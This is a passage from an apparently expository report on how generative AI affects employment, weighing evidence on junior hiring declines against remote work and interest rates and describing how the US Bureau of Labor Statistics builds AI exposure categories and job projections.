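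There are other explanations. Employers who want to cut costs often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young people most whatever the reason for the cuts. Gan describes a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger of the résumés of about 65 million US workers. At firms that advertised for staff to introduce generative AI, junior employment fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. The firms hired fewer junior workers; the fall wasn't caused by more of them leaving. Senior employment didn't change noticeably. These results support a link with AI but fit either explanation of why older workers were spared.

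Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Gan, Lambert and Schindler found that the occupations exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When they included both kinds of exposure in their analysis of hiring, the effect of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared, while the effect of remote work remained. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the earlier version of the payroll study, found that its results held without technology firms and without occupations that people can do remotely. It also controlled for shocks to individual firms, which should remove much of the effect of higher interest rates. And the falls were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, a pattern that remote work wouldn't obviously produce. AI therefore seems likely to be part of the cause, though its share is uncertain.

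The role of tacit knowledge is even less certain. Researchers could study people who enter an exposed occupation at 40, with years of general work experience but little practice in that occupation. If tacit knowledge of the job protects older workers, these newcomers should do almost as badly as new graduates. If employers are just reluctant to dismiss established staff, newcomers hired before the cuts should keep their jobs about as well as colleagues with longer experience in the occupation. Neither result would prove that AI lacks the knowledge, since employers may be wrong about what AI can do.

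### How the US government uses exposure

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) keeps its exposure categories separate from its job forecasts. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines five sources and places each occupation in one of four groups, from low to very high. TechInformed reports that three of the sources estimate what AI could do and two record what people use Claude and Microsoft Copilot for. Each occupation's group shows its exposure relative to other occupations.

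BLS warns that all five sources treat an occupation as a set of independent parts and ignore bottlenecks. The estimates of what AI could do also cover AI only up to mid-2023. Records of use are newer but are also distorted. Bick and colleagues found that OpenAI's classification put more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A lawyer who edits a contract with AI is probably doing part of a legal task, but the software that classifies the conversations usually has no information about the user's occupation. Similar errors in the Claude and Copilot data could make general office work look more exposed and specialised work less so.

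The categories rank occupations against each other, so work missing from the inventories affects them only if it is more common, or harder for AI, in some occupations than in others. Lawyers and managers probably do more unlisted work that is hard for AI than data-entry clerks do, so the categories probably rank them too high.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases its job projections on the assumption that technology will progress much as it has before, then adjusts particular occupations where it finds convincing evidence, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. BLS slides on generative AI show that it uses exposure scores to choose which occupations to study. It first used the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans and later the scores from Eloundou and colleagues.

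Two occupations in the top group therefore have quite different prospects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that employment of customer service representatives will fall by 5% between 2025 and 2035, while employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) shows total employment growing by 3.5%, office and administrative support shrinking by 4.0%, and computing and mathematical occupations growing by 7.3%. Legal occupations grow by 2.9%, even though the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* puts nearly all legal employment in the most exposed quarter.

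BLS has had some success in picking out vulnerable occupations. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The group included medical secretaries, whose numbers were growing fast, so employment in the other occupations fell by more than 0.2%. One year of data can't separate the effect of AI from that of the automation that was already shrinking office work.

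Gaps in the task lists affect these BLS projections much less than they affect a forecast that converts exposure directly into job losses. Past employment reflects everything people did at work, listed or not, so a trend based on it includes the demand for a lawyer's unlisted work. The gaps matter mainly when BLS chooses which occupations to study. If an occupation's exposed work is missing from O\*NET, its score may be too low for BLS to notice, and BLS will keep projecting the old trend. The larger risk is that AI makes past trends a poor guide to future employment, which would make the projections wrong even if the task lists were complete.
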